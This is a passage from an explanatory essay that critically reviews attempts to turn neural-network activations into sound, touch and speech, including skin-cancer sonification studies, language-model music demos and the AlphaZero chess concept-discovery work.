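People who turn the activations of an image classifier or a language model into sound usually use parameter-mapping sonification, in which data values set properties of a sound, such as pitch, loudness or duration. A Geiger counter works similarly, clicking faster as radiation increases. It is easy to understand because it turns one number into one property of sound. But a layer of a neural network may have a thousand numbers, and there is no obvious way to decide which of them should be high notes.

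### Choosing the rule

Even the two middle units of the spam filter described at the start can be turned into sound in several ways. Their activations were (2, 1) for the message that went to spam and (0, 2) for the one that went to the inbox. A designer could give each unit its own pitch, play them together, and let each activation set the loudness. The first message would then be a chord and the second a single note, because unit A is silent. The designer could also play the units one after the other and let each activation set the pitch, so the first message would fall in pitch and the second would rise. A careful listener could recover both numbers from either version, but playing the units together makes it obvious when one is inactive, while playing them in sequence makes it obvious which is more active.

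The tune also depends on the order in which the units are played, and the units in a layer have no natural order. Renumbering them could turn the falling tune into a rising one without changing the network's behaviour. The order of the notes is more meaningful when the data already have an order, as the tokens in a text or the steps in a training run do.

Training steps provide the order in a simple example by the programmer Christian Perone, *Listening to the neural network gradient norms during training*. He trained a four-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. At each step, he measured the norm of each layer's gradient, a single number for how strongly the error depends on that layer's weights. He turned it into a tone with the formula

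frequency = 200 + 100 × norm

Each tone lasts a hundredth of a second, and a short silence follows every group of four, so 200 training steps take about 12 seconds to play. When Perone set the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) far too high, the pitch rose sharply as the gradients exploded. The sound changed again when the calculation stopped producing valid numbers.

Because people hear pitch in ratios, the formula makes a rise in the norm from 1 to 2 sound like a jump of about five semitones, while a rise from 10 to 11 sounds like less than one and a half. Very large norms cause a worse problem, because a badly broken training run could briefly sound like one in which nothing was happening. The program produces 44,100 samples per second, which can't represent any frequency above 22,050 hertz. A norm of 441 should give a tone of 44,300 hertz, but its samples are identical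 to those of the 200-hertz tone for a norm of zero.

Perone offered his clips as a demonstration and did not test listeners. One reader, a blind engineer who trains neural networks, commented that he already followed training by having a screen reader speak the figures. He thought the tones would give him a better intuition for what was happening, and he could still check exact values with the screen reader, but he wanted the tones to be easier on the ears. This is a plausible use for sonification, but listeners would learn how training is going and very little about what the network has learned.

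### Three ways to hear a skin-cancer classifier

Winters, Kalra and Walker (2019), in *Hearing Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make a trained model's activations audible. Their classifier looks at a photograph taken through a dermoscope, a magnifier with a light that doctors use to examine skin, and judges whether a mole or other lesion is malignant. Its second-to-last layer has 1,024 units. The researchers turned these activations into sound in three ways:

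- every unit became a note;
- a single scale ran from good to bad;
- a small set of pitches showed how close the image was to each of fewer than 20 typical patterns of activation.

Giving every unit a note keeps the most information, but 1,024 notes are too many to follow. If they were played one after another within five seconds, each would last less than five milliseconds. If they were played together and spread evenly over the roughly ten octaves people can hear, neighbouring notes would be about an eighth of a semitone apart.

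The single scale, by contrast, is easy to hear, but it mostly conveys the classifier's prediction, which a screen could show as a percentage.

An algorithm called *k*-means finds the typical patterns by sorting the activation vectors of many known images into groups. It picks some vectors at random as centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. The result depends on the random start, so for a later version of the system, Walker, Rehg and colleagues ran the algorithm 100 times and kept the solution with the smallest error (*Dermoscopy diagnosis of cancerous lesions utilizing dual deep learning algorithms*, 2019).

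Each centre gets its own pitch. Winters and colleagues placed the pitches a fourth apart, the interval that opens "Here Comes the Bride". A fourth is five semitones, so the 14 gaps between 15 pitches span 70 semitones, or almost six octaves. If the lowest note is 55 hertz, the highest is about 3,100. With 20 pitches, the highest would be about 13,300 hertz, far above the top key on a piano. Wide spacing helps listeners tell the notes apart, but it leaves room for only a few.

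Measuring closeness to a few centres can also hide differences that matter to the model. Suppose that the spam filter's activations form two groups, with an inbox centre at (0, 2) and a spam centre at (4, 2). Compare these two messages:

| Message | Activations (A, B) | Distance to inbox centre | Distance to spam centre | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two links, no mention of the name | (3, 0) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | Spam |
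| Four links, three mentions of the name | (3, 4) | 3.6 | 2.2 | −2.4 | Inbox |

The two messages would sound the same, although the filter treats them in opposite ways. With 15 centres and 1,024 units, many different activation vectors must share the same sound. Whether this causes mistakes in practice depends on which activation vectors real images produce.

Winters and colleagues tested the three designs on seven people with no experience of the task, who were most accurate with the simple scale. A dermatologist preferred the version with cluster centres, which may suit an expert who wants more than a verdict. But he was only one person and had a stake in the project, and his preference doesn't show that he diagnosed more accurately with it.

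Based on this work, Winters and colleagues advise designers to reduce a layer to 10 to 15 dimensions and make two to five of them prominent. This is a sensible rule of thumb, although it comes from one classifier and very few listeners. Even a well-designed sonification that followed this advice would present about 1% as many values as the original layer.

### Clinical studies in which people stopped listening

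Walker and colleagues originally wanted doctors to diagnose by ear, as they do with a stethoscope. They say this worked while they were developing the system, but give no figures. A clinic was a poor place to listen, partly because of background noise, so they made listening optional. Instead, they had a second classifier analyse the sounds or a person look at their spectrograms.

The laboratory study used 482 images, half benign and half malignant. The researchers converted the activations for each image into a five-second sound, trained classifiers on 80% of the sounds, and tested them on the rest. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malignant case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

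The original image classifier had an AUC of 0.976. A second classifier that received the raw sound reached 0.931, and one that received pictures of the spectrograms reached 0.988. However, the 482 images came from the same database that the image classifier was built on, so it may have responded to them more clearly than it would to images from new patients. Any such advantage would carry over into the sounds.

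The clinical study is a better test. It covered 63 lesions at a Tel Aviv clinic, all of which a dermatologist had already found suspicious enough to biopsy. On biopsy, 28 were malignant by the study's definition and 35 were benign. Sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions that a method identifies as malignant, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it identifies as benign.

The image classifier's specificity was 91%, but its sensitivity seems to have been about 50% (the paper's wording is unclear). To classify the sounds, someone inspected each spectrogram and called the lesion malignant if the spectrogram showed frequencies above 3,000 hertz or at least four spikes from a saw-tooth wave, a harsh, buzzing tone. This method had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 69%.

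The abstract reports "a sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 91%", but it takes the better figure from each method, with sensitivity from the spectrograms and specificity from the image classifier. Neither obvious way of combining the methods would achieve both figures. If doctors removed a lesion whenever either method flagged it, specificity could be no higher than 69%. If they required both to flag it, sensitivity could be no higher than about 50%. The reported predictive values also mix the two methods. The paper reports that 88.9% of lesions flagged as malignant were malignant (24 out of 27), but the 24 correct detections come from the spectrograms and the 3 false alarms come from the image classifier. The spectrogram method had 11 false alarms, so its correct figure is 24 out of 35, or 69%.

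It is also doubtful that sound was responsible for the extra detections. The system makes the sound from the image classifier's activations, so the sound can't contain any information about the lesion that the activations lack. The spectrogram method caught about ten more malignant lesions than the image classifier, but it also raised eight more false alarms. Walker and colleagues could perhaps have got a similar result by lowering the score at which the image classifier calls a lesion malignant. Training a second classifier directly on the 1,024 activations would show whether converting them to sound adds anything.

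The researchers also seem to have set the exact rules for reading the spectrograms after examining the clinic's images, which would tend to make the results look better than they would be for new patients. Of the 28 "skin cancers", 15 were unusual moles that doctors remove as a precaution, 11 were carcinomas and only 2 were melanomas. The spectrogram method caught all 11 carcinomas.

In a follow-up, *Skin cancer detection by deep learning and sound analysis algorithms*, Dascalu and David (2019) asked whether a cheap skin magnifier could replace an advanced dermoscope. They used both devices to photograph lesions from 73 patients and trained a second classifier on the resulting sounds. The two papers share a trial registration and nearly the same enrolment dates, so they probably include many of the same patients.

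With the cheap magnifier, sensitivity was 91.7% and specificity was 41.8%. The difference from the better device was not statistically significant, though a study of this size could easily miss a real one. Dascalu and David had tried 21 settings and chosen the one with the best F2-score, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of flagged lesions that are malignant) and gives sensitivity more weight:

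F2 = 5 × precision × sensitivity / (4 × precision + sensitivity)

The chosen setting had an F2-score of 81.8%, only slightly higher than the score of about 79% from a rule that flagged every lesion. Because 31 of the 73 lesions were malignant, that rule would have a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 42%.

In this study, people could not tell the cases apart by looking at the raw sound waves. Dascalu and David left a comparison between their algorithm and human readers to future work.

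Dascalu, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Non-melanoma skin cancer diagnosis*, merged the image classifier and the sound classifier into one network. They tested it on existing photographs of carcinomas and of harmless growths that can look like them.

| Study | What produced the diagnosis | Lesions or images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues, clinic | Image classifier alone | 63 | about 50% | 91% |
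| Walker and colleagues, clinic | Person looking at spectrograms | 63 | 86% | 69% |
| Dascalu and David, cheap magnifier | Second classifier on the sounds | 73 | 91.7% | 41.8% |
| Dascalu and David, advanced dermoscope | Second classifier on the sounds | 73 | 89.5% | 57.8% |
| Dascalu and colleagues, dermoscope | Merged image and sound classifiers | 165 | 95.5% | 57.6% |
| Dascalu and colleagues, smartphone | Merged image and sound classifiers | 198 | 75.3% | 71.4% |

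None of these figures comes from a person listening. The 2021 study also doesn't report how the merged network would have performed without the sound, so it can't show that sonification helped. The network was right on 74.8% of the smartphone photographs, but always answering "cancer" would have been right on 86%, because 170 of the 198 showed cancer.

Bostel Technologies funded both 2019 studies. Dascalu and two other researchers on the first study are inventors on a patent for the system and shareholders in Bostel. According to the papers, the funder had no part in designing the studies. Still, an independent team would need to repeat them before anyone could rely on the results. Only a test with listeners would show whether the sounds make the classifier easier to understand.

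### Speech-like sounds for faces

In the melanoma system, people chose the mapping from activations to sound. A network can also learn the mapping, as in Earballs, a system from *Deep Sensory Substitution* (Port, Kim and Patel, 2020) that turns photographs of faces into sounds a little over a second long.

Earballs belongs to a tradition of using sound to help people see. The best-known system, the vOICe, dates from 1992 and treats a picture as a spectrogram. It plays the columns from left to right, gives each row its own frequency, and makes brighter pixels louder. It conveys only the pixels, so the listener has to work out what they depict. Earballs instead starts with FaceNet, a network that turns each face into a vector of 128 numbers. FaceNet is trained so that vectors for photographs of the same person are close together and those for different people are far apart.

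A second network, the generator, turns this vector into sound. Its training has two goals. The sound should resemble human speech, so a third network tries to tell the generator's output from real recordings, and the generator learns to fool it. And faces that FaceNet considers similar should sound similar. For each pair of faces, the penalty for breaking this rule is proportional to

| (distance between faces / average distance between faces) − (distance between sounds / average distance between sounds) |

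For example, suppose the distances between three faces are 0.6, 1.2 and 1.2, with an average of 1. If the distances between their sounds are 120, 240 and 240, with an average of 200, the ratios of each distance to its average match and the penalty is zero. If all three sounds are 200 apart, their ratios are 1, 1 and 1, and the penalties for the three pairs are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. One version of Earballs measured the distance between sounds with a scale based on human hearing, and another compared the waveforms.

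The training worked well by its own measure. On the scale based on hearing, the correlation between face distances and sound distances was 0.99, compared with 0.09 for a baseline generator trained without the penalty.

Port and colleagues then tested 21 people by video call. Each person received three reference sounds, made from photographs of three different people, and sorted eight more by which reference they most resembled. Their only training was watching a short example.

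| Version | Listeners | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Earballs, distances based on hearing | 9 | 66.7% |
| Earballs, distances between waveforms | 6 | 66.7% |
| Baseline without the distance penalty | 6 | 56.7% |
| Guessing | – | 33.3% |

The listeners did clearly better than chance with Earballs, so the sound conveyed some of what FaceNet had represented. But they also did better than chance with the baseline, and with Earballs they got less than one more answer right out of eight. With so few people, this difference could easily be luck. The huge improvement in the computed correlation therefore brought at most a modest improvement in what people could hear.

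The test was also easier because it left out difficult cases. Port and colleagues discarded about 68% of the tests they generated because FaceNet's vectors did not cleanly separate the three people. This is reasonable for checking whether the sound preserves what FaceNet represents, since FaceNet's own mistakes would otherwise count as failures of the sound. But someone using the system to recognise people in daily life would meet the difficult cases too.

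There was also a trade-off between faithfulness and legibility. As the researchers gave the distance penalty more weight, the sounds went from one clear speaker to a noisy chorus and finally to plain noise, at which point they were hard to tell apart by ear. The researchers chose a weight that preserved the distances without ruining the sound. The tuned version of L-MAC similarly produced a more pleasant recording that was somewhat less faithful.

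Even a listener who sorted every sound correctly would learn only which faces FaceNet treats as alike, not whether it relies on the nose, the glasses or the lighting. Port and colleagues expect that people would need considerable time to learn such a system. They cite one encouraging case, in which a researcher trained himself to recognise 15 hand postures from sounds based on another network's features and did better than chance. He had designed the system himself, so other people may not do as well.

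### Playing a language model

Language models suit sonification in that they process text in order, so the tokens can set the rhythm. But they produce far more numbers than a skin-cancer classifier. The hobby project *LLM Sonification*, by a programmer known as tedkyi, uses the small model GPT-2, which produces 13 vectors of 768 numbers for each token, or almost 10,000 in total.

The project cuts this down with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The program runs about 1,000 varied sentences through GPT-2 and finds 16 such directions for each of the 13 vectors. For a new sentence, it measures the activations along those directions and converts the results into one note per word for each of three instruments. A flute plays the vector from before the first layer, a clarinet plays one from the middle of the model, and strings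 play the last one. A web page highlights each word as its notes play.

A listener who hears the flute and the strings move differently might infer that the model has changed how it represents a word. But the directions in which activations vary most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most, so a sonification built on them might miss something small but influential, like Claude's J-space.

*LLM Forest Orchestra*, another web demonstration, turns a model's activations and attention patterns into layers of music. Users can choose the instruments and the scale, such as a pentatonic scale, which has five notes per octave. The scale makes the music pleasant whatever the data are, but it also rounds the values, so different activations that fall on the same note sound identical. The program also has a mode for ordinary computers that replaces the model's activations with stand-in data called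 "mock latents".

The mock mode suggests a simple test of whether listeners can tell real activations from invented ones, similar to checking a saliency map by replacing the network's weights with random ones. If they can't after some practice, they are probably hearing the composer's choices rather than the model. A harder test would be to play listeners the music for two sentences and have them match each piece to its sentence. Neither demonstration reports a test of this kind.

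*Dialog* (Füllemann, 2025), a master's thesis in sound design, puts the listener in virtual reality with a version of Qwen. It turns the vectors for the model's tokens into bell-like sounds and four-part harmony, while the listener's movements control textures made from cello and koto recordings. If the listener turns on the model's written reasoning, its tokens become audible too. Füllemann left attention out of the sound because it was too complex, and instead drew lines from each new token to the three earlier tokens that received the most attention.

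He tested *Dialog* with users, but the test was qualitative and meant to improve the design. His aims were partly artistic, and he hoped that people would use language models more consciously. An experience can achieve that without helping anyone predict what the model will do.

Yu (2026), in *Listening to Black Boxes*, describes a student project that applies parameter mapping to neural networks, including language models. He asks whether beautiful sound might be a sign that a model is well trained. A test of this idea would have to rule out the designer's choice of scale and instruments as the source of the beauty, and the project has no published results yet. *Noise through to twos and sevens* (2025), an artwork from the University of Manchester, turns data from a network's training into sound and images as the network moves from noise to order. It is not presented as a test.

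Nobody appears to have published a controlled listening test using the activations of a large language model. Any list of numbers can be turned into sound, so without such a test these projects don't show that people can learn anything about a model by listening to its activations.

### The case for explanations in sound

In *Towards Sonification in Multimodal and User-friendly Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schuller, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should take sound much more seriously. Their strongest point is that people can listen while their eyes are busy. A surgeon can't keep looking up at a heatmap, and a passenger in a self-driving car may be looking elsewhere when the car does something that needs explaining. Sound can also help people who can't see a display.

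Schuller and colleagues also argue that a saliency map works well for a photograph but not for bank transactions or readings from several medical sensors, which have no natural layout on a page. Many such data change over time, as sound does, and people can follow music in which several rhythms and harmonies overlap. They therefore want to turn weights, gradients and other internal values into sound, for models of all kinds. They mention spoken explanations as another possibility.

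They also make a much stronger claim, that a person has "a better ability to perceive and understand massive information audibly than visually", but they cite no evidence for it. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge that no benchmark existed for comparing a sonified explanation with a visual one.

The experiments on sonified models don't support the claim either. Winters and colleagues recommend at most 15 dimensions, which is not a massive number, and their novices did best with a single scale. Walker and colleagues started with a system for listening but ended up having people look at pictures of the sound, partly because of the conditions in the clinic and partly because they found the differences between benign and malignant cases easy to see. None of this proves that sight is better, because nobody in these studies presented the same activations to some people as sound and to others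 as a picture.

General research on sonified data can't fill this gap by itself. *Two Empirical Studies on Audiovisual Semiotics of Uncertainty* (2025) pairs sounds with pictures to convey probabilities, and notes that little earlier research had combined the two. Such experiments may help designers choose intuitive sounds. But unlike a probability, the activation of one unit among 1,024 often has no known meaning, however clearly someone hears it.

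Schuller and colleagues also hope that sonification will help satisfy people's right to an explanation of AI decisions. It could if the sound were speech, or if the decision were about a recording, since an audible heatmap could then play the relevant part. A chord based on a lender's model would be much less useful to the mortgage applicant described earlier, who couldn't dispute it until someone told her what each note meant.

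## Comparing sight, hearing, touch and speech as ways to present an explanation

In the AudioMNIST user study, people found audible heatmaps easier to interpret than visual ones, but that model's input was already audio. Most explanations of AI models could take several forms, and few experiments have compared them directly. However, psychologists and designers of hospital monitors have measured how much people can take in through each sense. Listeners in those studies usually knew what the sounds stood for, such as a patient's heart rate. Someone listening to a neural network often wouldn't, so these results may be optimistic.

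### How much people can hear at once

Hearing is better than sight at detecting brief events. Listeners can notice a silent gap of two or three milliseconds in a steady noise, but a light that flickers 60 times a second, or about once every 17 milliseconds, usually looks steady. Sound might therefore suit data in which timing matters, such as short bursts of activity in a unit.

But people can notice fast sounds without being able to follow their order. When a high note and a low note alternate slowly, people hear one tune, but when the notes alternate quickly, people hear two separate lines, each repeating a single note. Psychologists call these lines streams, and *Measuring the Effects of Display Design and Individual Differences* (Schuett, 2019) reviews the research on them. If a designer played a layer's units as a fast run of high and low notes, listeners might hear two streams and lose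 track of the order of the units.

People can also follow only a few streams at once. In one experiment Schuett describes, people listened to a Bach fugue with up to five voices and reported how many they heard. When more than three voices were playing, they tended to report too few. Schuett had earlier tried to raise this limit by giving each stream its own pitch and tone colour, but at high speeds people still heard only three.

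Recognising individual notes is hard too. In a 1952 test, listeners gave each tone a number and had to identify it when they heard it again. They could do this reliably for about four pitches, or about five after several days of practice. The skin-cancer sonification described earlier used a separate pitch for each of up to 20 typical patterns of activation, so most listeners probably couldn't have named the pattern from its pitch alone.

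One stream can carry several variables, though. For his thesis, which Bruce Walker of the skin-cancer project supervised, Schuett tested 100 people on five variables in three streams. In one version, the variables described the weather:

- In the left ear, a tone's pitch stood for temperature, and the speed at which it wavered stood for humidity.
- In the centre, the loudness of a chord stood for cloud cover.
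- In the right ear, the loudness of a hiss stood for wind speed, and a filter that changed its character stood for air pressure.

Each recording lasted ten seconds, and listeners learned which variable to describe, for example as rising over time, only after it had finished. They were right 44.5% of the time at first. After about 45 minutes of practice with feedback, this rose to 55.7%, but individual scores still ranged from 25% to 80%. People with more musical experience tended to do better.

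Matching the sounds to their meanings helped a little. Averaged over both tests, people scored 53% when two sound designers had chosen the mapping and 47% when Schuett had assigned it at random. After practice, the best and worst of his four versions no longer differed significantly. This is mildly encouraging for sonified networks, where sounds rarely match their meanings as naturally as a hiss matches wind.

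A more serious problem is that one sound can hide changes in another. In a separate test, Schuett asked the same people whether two recordings were identical. The table shows how often they noticed a real change.

| What changed | Without a second tone | With a second tone |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the first tone wavered | 97–99% | 42% |
| The filter on the hiss | 94% | 42% |
| The loudness of the hiss | 87% | 19% |

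They also reported a change in about a fifth of the identical pairs, so a rate of 19% means they hardly heard the difference. If each sound stood for a unit in a network, a newly active unit could mask a change in another unit. A bar chart doesn't have this problem, because adding a bar leaves the others just as easy to see.

### Looking back to compare

Sight has a similar limit for moving objects. In laboratory tests, people can usually keep track of only about four identical moving dots at once. But most explanations are static pictures, which people can study one part at a time.

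Schuett notes that his listeners faced an unusually hard task. In an equivalent visual test, a researcher would show someone five graphs for ten seconds, take them away, and only then ask about one of them. Nobody has to read graphs that way outside a laboratory. His study had no visual version, so it can't show how well people would have done with one.

Comparing sounds also takes longer than comparing pictures. Suppose a researcher has ten five-second clips, each presenting a layer's activations for a different input. Playing both clips in each of the 45 possible pairs takes seven and a half minutes, whereas ten pictures fit side by side on one page. A replay button helps, but the listener still has to remember the first clip while playing the second.

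Exact values are also hard to judge from sound, because listeners need a substitute for a graph's labelled axes. In experiments that Schuett reviews, people estimated values more accurately when extra sounds marked the scale or when they had been trained, but combining the two brought no additional benefit.

Practice may explain part of the difference between the senses. Li and Walker (2019), in *Mixed Speech and Non-Speech Auditory Displays*, point out that people have often had less training in using hearing than sight for such tasks. Children learn to read graphs at school, for example, but hardly anyone learns to interpret a sonification.

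### Monitoring while busy with something else

The best argument for sound is still Schuller and colleagues' point that people can listen while their eyes are busy. *Sonification and augmented cognition* adds that people find it easier to do two tasks at once when they use different senses for each. Someone reading a document can notice a warning tone more easily than a small change in the corner of the screen.

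Research on anaesthesia gives this argument some support. In one study that Schuett cites, people tried to keep a simulated patient alive by monitoring eight vital signs. They did better with sound alone than with a visual display or with both together. When other researchers repeated the experiment with trainee anaesthetists and six vital signs, sound did not improve accuracy, but the trainees responded faster with both sound and a visual display.

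The best number of streams depends on how many signals are likely to change at once. In a third study, people noticed a change in one vital sign most accurately when a single stream carried all six signs. When several signs changed at once, people did better if the signs were spread over more streams. A designer monitoring a neural network this way would need to know whether problems usually affect one unit or many.

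Noticing that something has changed is also easier than working out what it means. When nurses learned eight alarm melodies for different medical problems, even those with musical training identified only about 64% correctly, which the researchers considered too unreliable for a hospital. A company might therefore use one simple sound to alert an operator when a probe detects something suspicious in a model, and show the details on a screen. The sound would only be as reliable as the probe. It would also need a quiet room, since background noise was one reason the doctors in the melanoma study stopped listening.

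### Text, voice and a visible agent

Speech can name a cause, which a tone can't, but it is slow. The natural language autoencoders described earlier produce up to about 500 tokens for each activation, or roughly 375 English words. Reading a description of that length aloud at 150 words a minute takes two and a half minutes, while someone with the text can search it for the word "test" in a second or two.

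*Let me explain!* (Weitz, Schiller and colleagues, 2020) studied how the form of a verbal explanation affects people's trust. Sixty people each spoke the same ten English words to a speech recogniser. Two of the words, "core" and "eleven", were not in its vocabulary, so it was certain to get them wrong.

After each word, the participants saw a spectrogram with some areas marked in green, which supported the recogniser's answer, and others in red, which counted against it. To make these pictures, the researchers used a method called LIME:

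1. A program divides the spectrogram into patches.
2. It greys out random patches many times and records how the recogniser responds.
3. It fits a simple model that predicts the recogniser's response from which patches are visible.
4. The simple model's weights show which patches mattered most.

One group of 15 saw only the pictures. The other three groups, also of 15, received comments from an agent called Gloria, such as the recogniser's confidence or which speech sound had helped it most. One group read these comments, another heard them, and a third heard them and saw an animated woman who moved her lips and pointed at the spectrogram.

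Average trust in the system was 4.48 without Gloria, 4.89 with text, 5.12 with voice and 5.42 with the visible agent. The upward trend was statistically significant, but the individual steps are less certain. Text and voice differed by only 0.23, while scores within those two groups typically varied by 0.8 to 0.95 around the average. With 15 people in a group, that difference could easily be chance. The group without Gloria also received less information, so its lower trust may have had nothing to do with her personality.

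However, participants' ratings of the pictures did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group's average was below 5 out of 7. Weitz and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's opinion of another. Participants may have trusted the recogniser more partly because they liked the agent that talked about it.

This kind of trust can do harm. Suppose a recogniser gets 20 of 100 words wrong, and a user who can't hear the recordings has to decide which answers to accept. Without an agent, she accepts 65 answers, including 5 wrong ones. With a friendly agent, she accepts 90, including 16 wrong ones. Her trust has gone up, but she catches only 4 of the 20 mistakes instead of 15. If the explanations had helped her understand the recogniser, she would have accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

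Weitz and colleagues did not test for understanding of this kind. Their participants knew which word they had spoken, so they could tell whether the recogniser was right without any explanation. The researchers had also chosen words for which LIME reliably produced clear pictures. A better test would ask people to predict how the recogniser would label a new recording. In two earlier studies of saliency maps that Weitz and colleagues cite, people correctly guessed an image classifier's answer only about 60% of the time.

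Participants said they wanted to be told in words why the recogniser had misunderstood a sound, and what the picture would have looked like for the correct word. Several also wanted to ask questions. An agent could offer all this in plain text, without a face.

### Explanations for people who can't see the picture

Replacing a heatmap with sound doesn't automatically make it usable for someone who can't see. In *Natural Language Interaction for Morphology-Aware Audification*, Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt (2026) report on their survey of 57 tools for turning data into sound. Only nine were designed specifically for blind and low-vision people, and only four of those were still active. Most of the tools still required users to see plots and sliders to control the sound.

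These tools are for scientific data rather than AI models, but a sonified network with a visual control panel would exclude the same people. Blind and sighted people may also interpret the same sound differently. Schuett describes an experiment in which sighted people took a higher pitch to mean more money, while blind participants tended to take it to mean less. One of them explained that a bigger bag of money is heavier, and heavy things make deeper sounds. If a bank used rising pitch to show that income had counted in an applicant's favour, some listeners might understand the opposite.

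Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt try to avoid such misunderstandings by adding words. Their program analyses a recording of data, such as a heartbeat or an earthquake, and speeds it up or slows it down until people can hear its structure. A language model then describes the results of the analysis in text that a screen reader can read aloud. Users can type or dictate requests, for instance to hear one event again.

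The program sped up 125 minutes of ground movement from the 2004 Sumatra earthquake by a factor of 5,386, producing a sound about 1.4 seconds long. The language model told the listener to expect a low thud followed by an uneven, fading rumble. The program also found the main shock and four aftershocks, which users could ask to hear separately.

The language model receives only numbers that the program has calculated, never the original data. Vallejo Budziszewski and Gross-Vogt say this prevents it from inventing properties of the signal, which seems too strong because a language model can still misreport a number or add a claim that no number supports. Keeping the numbers makes such mistakes easier to find. The language model also can't hear the finished sound, so it can't check whether the intended thud sounds like one.

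The same approach could work for a saliency map. A program could calculate that 70% of the relevance in a photograph of a husky falls on the snow and 10% on the dog, and a screen reader could speak those figures. This would be more useful than turning every pixel into a note, and sighted people might prefer it too. But any faults in the map would carry over into the figures.

The two researchers are still evaluating their system with blind and low-vision participants, among others, and had published no results when they described it in September 2026. They want to know whether a blind person can complete a whole analysis without help from a sighted person. People who design explanations of AI decisions could use the same test. A blind loan applicant, for example, should be able to find the main reason for a rejection, ask about it and challenge it on her own.

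### Touching and walking around a network

Raised dots could present a heatmap by touch. Braille dots are about 2.5 millimetres apart, so a sheet of A4 paper has room for roughly 10,000. Many image classifiers receive photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, about 50,000 in total, so a map with a value for each pixel would not fit. A coarser map would fit, such as the grid of 7 by 7 values that Grad-CAM produces for a typical classifier of this kind before a program enlarges it to cover the photograph. But a fingertip covers only a few dots at a time, so the reader has to build the picture from memory, much as a listener does with sound.

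*AIive* (Lyu, Li and Wang, 2021) lets people handle a small neural network in virtual reality. The network sorts photographs of faces into seven categories. Its neurons float in space as glowing spheres, and users can pause the training to add, delete or move them with virtual hands.

The spheres attract and repel one another. The attraction between two connected neurons is *kₐW*, where *W* is the strength of their connection, and the repulsion is *kᵣ/d²*, where *d* is the distance between them. For two neurons on their own, the forces balance when

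d = √(kᵣ / (kₐW))

A connection four times as strong therefore halves the distance. This is easy to understand with two neurons, but in a whole network every sphere also pushes and pulls on the others, so two weakly connected spheres can end up close together because of their neighbours.

In *AIive*, moving a sphere by hand changes the weights of its connections. As the sphere moves, the user hears the network's accuracy as a pitch and can search for the place where it is highest. This makes the effect of changing weights easy to notice but gives very little control. A hand can move a sphere in only three dimensions, while a first-layer neuron has 2,304 incoming weights, one for each pixel in a 48 by 48 photograph. *AIive* also shows all the pixels as a single sphere, which hides what each first-layer neuron responds to.

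Lyu and colleagues list touch among the senses that *AIive* uses, but they describe no device that lets users feel the spheres. They planned a user study to find out whether the system helps people learn how networks train, but they don't report one. They also acknowledge that the headset could handle only simple networks.

Füllemann did test *Dialog*, the virtual-reality encounter with a language model described earlier, by watching 13 people try it and then interviewing them. Most found it pleasant, and their favourite feature was pinching the air to move, turn and enlarge the cloud of tokens. But nine didn't realise that their movements were changing the sound, and eight paid little attention to what the model said, mostly because it spoke too slowly. With written reasoning turned on, one exchange took two to four minutes.

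Five participants felt that the model had a character. Three felt sorry for it, because of its tone of voice or because it reasoned at such length about simple questions. As with Gloria, the voice affected how people felt about the system but didn't necessarily help them understand how it worked.

Füllemann did not test whether people had learned anything about the model, and he says the project offers only very limited insight for explaining AI. He changed several features after the test but did not evaluate the new version. He noticed that when the model repeated the phrase "no emojis, no extra words", a similar sequence of chords came back. A listener might learn to recognise such repetitions, although in this case anyone reading the text would have noticed the repeated phrase.

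## Teaching people what a model knows

Experiments on explanations usually measure whether people like them, or whether people can predict what activates one part of a model. A stricter test of legibility is whether studying an explanation teaches people to do something that only the model could do before. They should fail before studying it and succeed on new cases afterwards. Ideally, a control group would practise for just as long without the explanation and improve less. Researchers have tried this test with chess grandmasters and eye doctors, but neither experiment included such a control group.

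### Looking for chess ideas that people lack

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that it developed many of the same concepts as human players (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people don't (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

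AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that tries out possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that the search preferred with weaker ones that it had considered. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's activation space, as researchers do with probes and steering. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest entries (ignoring minus signs and adding them up) that satisfies

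v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

after every move t. Here z⁺ₜ is a layer's activation vector in the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the one in the weaker continuation.

Suppose the layer has only two units. After one move, the preferred continuation produces activations of (2, 1) and the weaker one (1, 1). After two moves, they produce (3, 1) and (1, 2). The vector (1, 0) works because it gives the preferred continuation a higher value both times, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1. The vector (0, 1) fails at the second move, where it gives 1 against 2. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the formula, so a working version has to require some minimum gap between the values. A concept found this way might be something the plan increases, such as the activity of White's pieces. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

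Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. To find more advanced ideas, the researchers started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% against the weaker one. The researchers then filtered the vectors in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it to copy the final version's choices in some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

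The second filter estimated novelty. The researchers collected activations from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, found the main directions in each set, and tried to rebuild the concept vector from a fixed number of them:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero directions

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 candidates after both filters.

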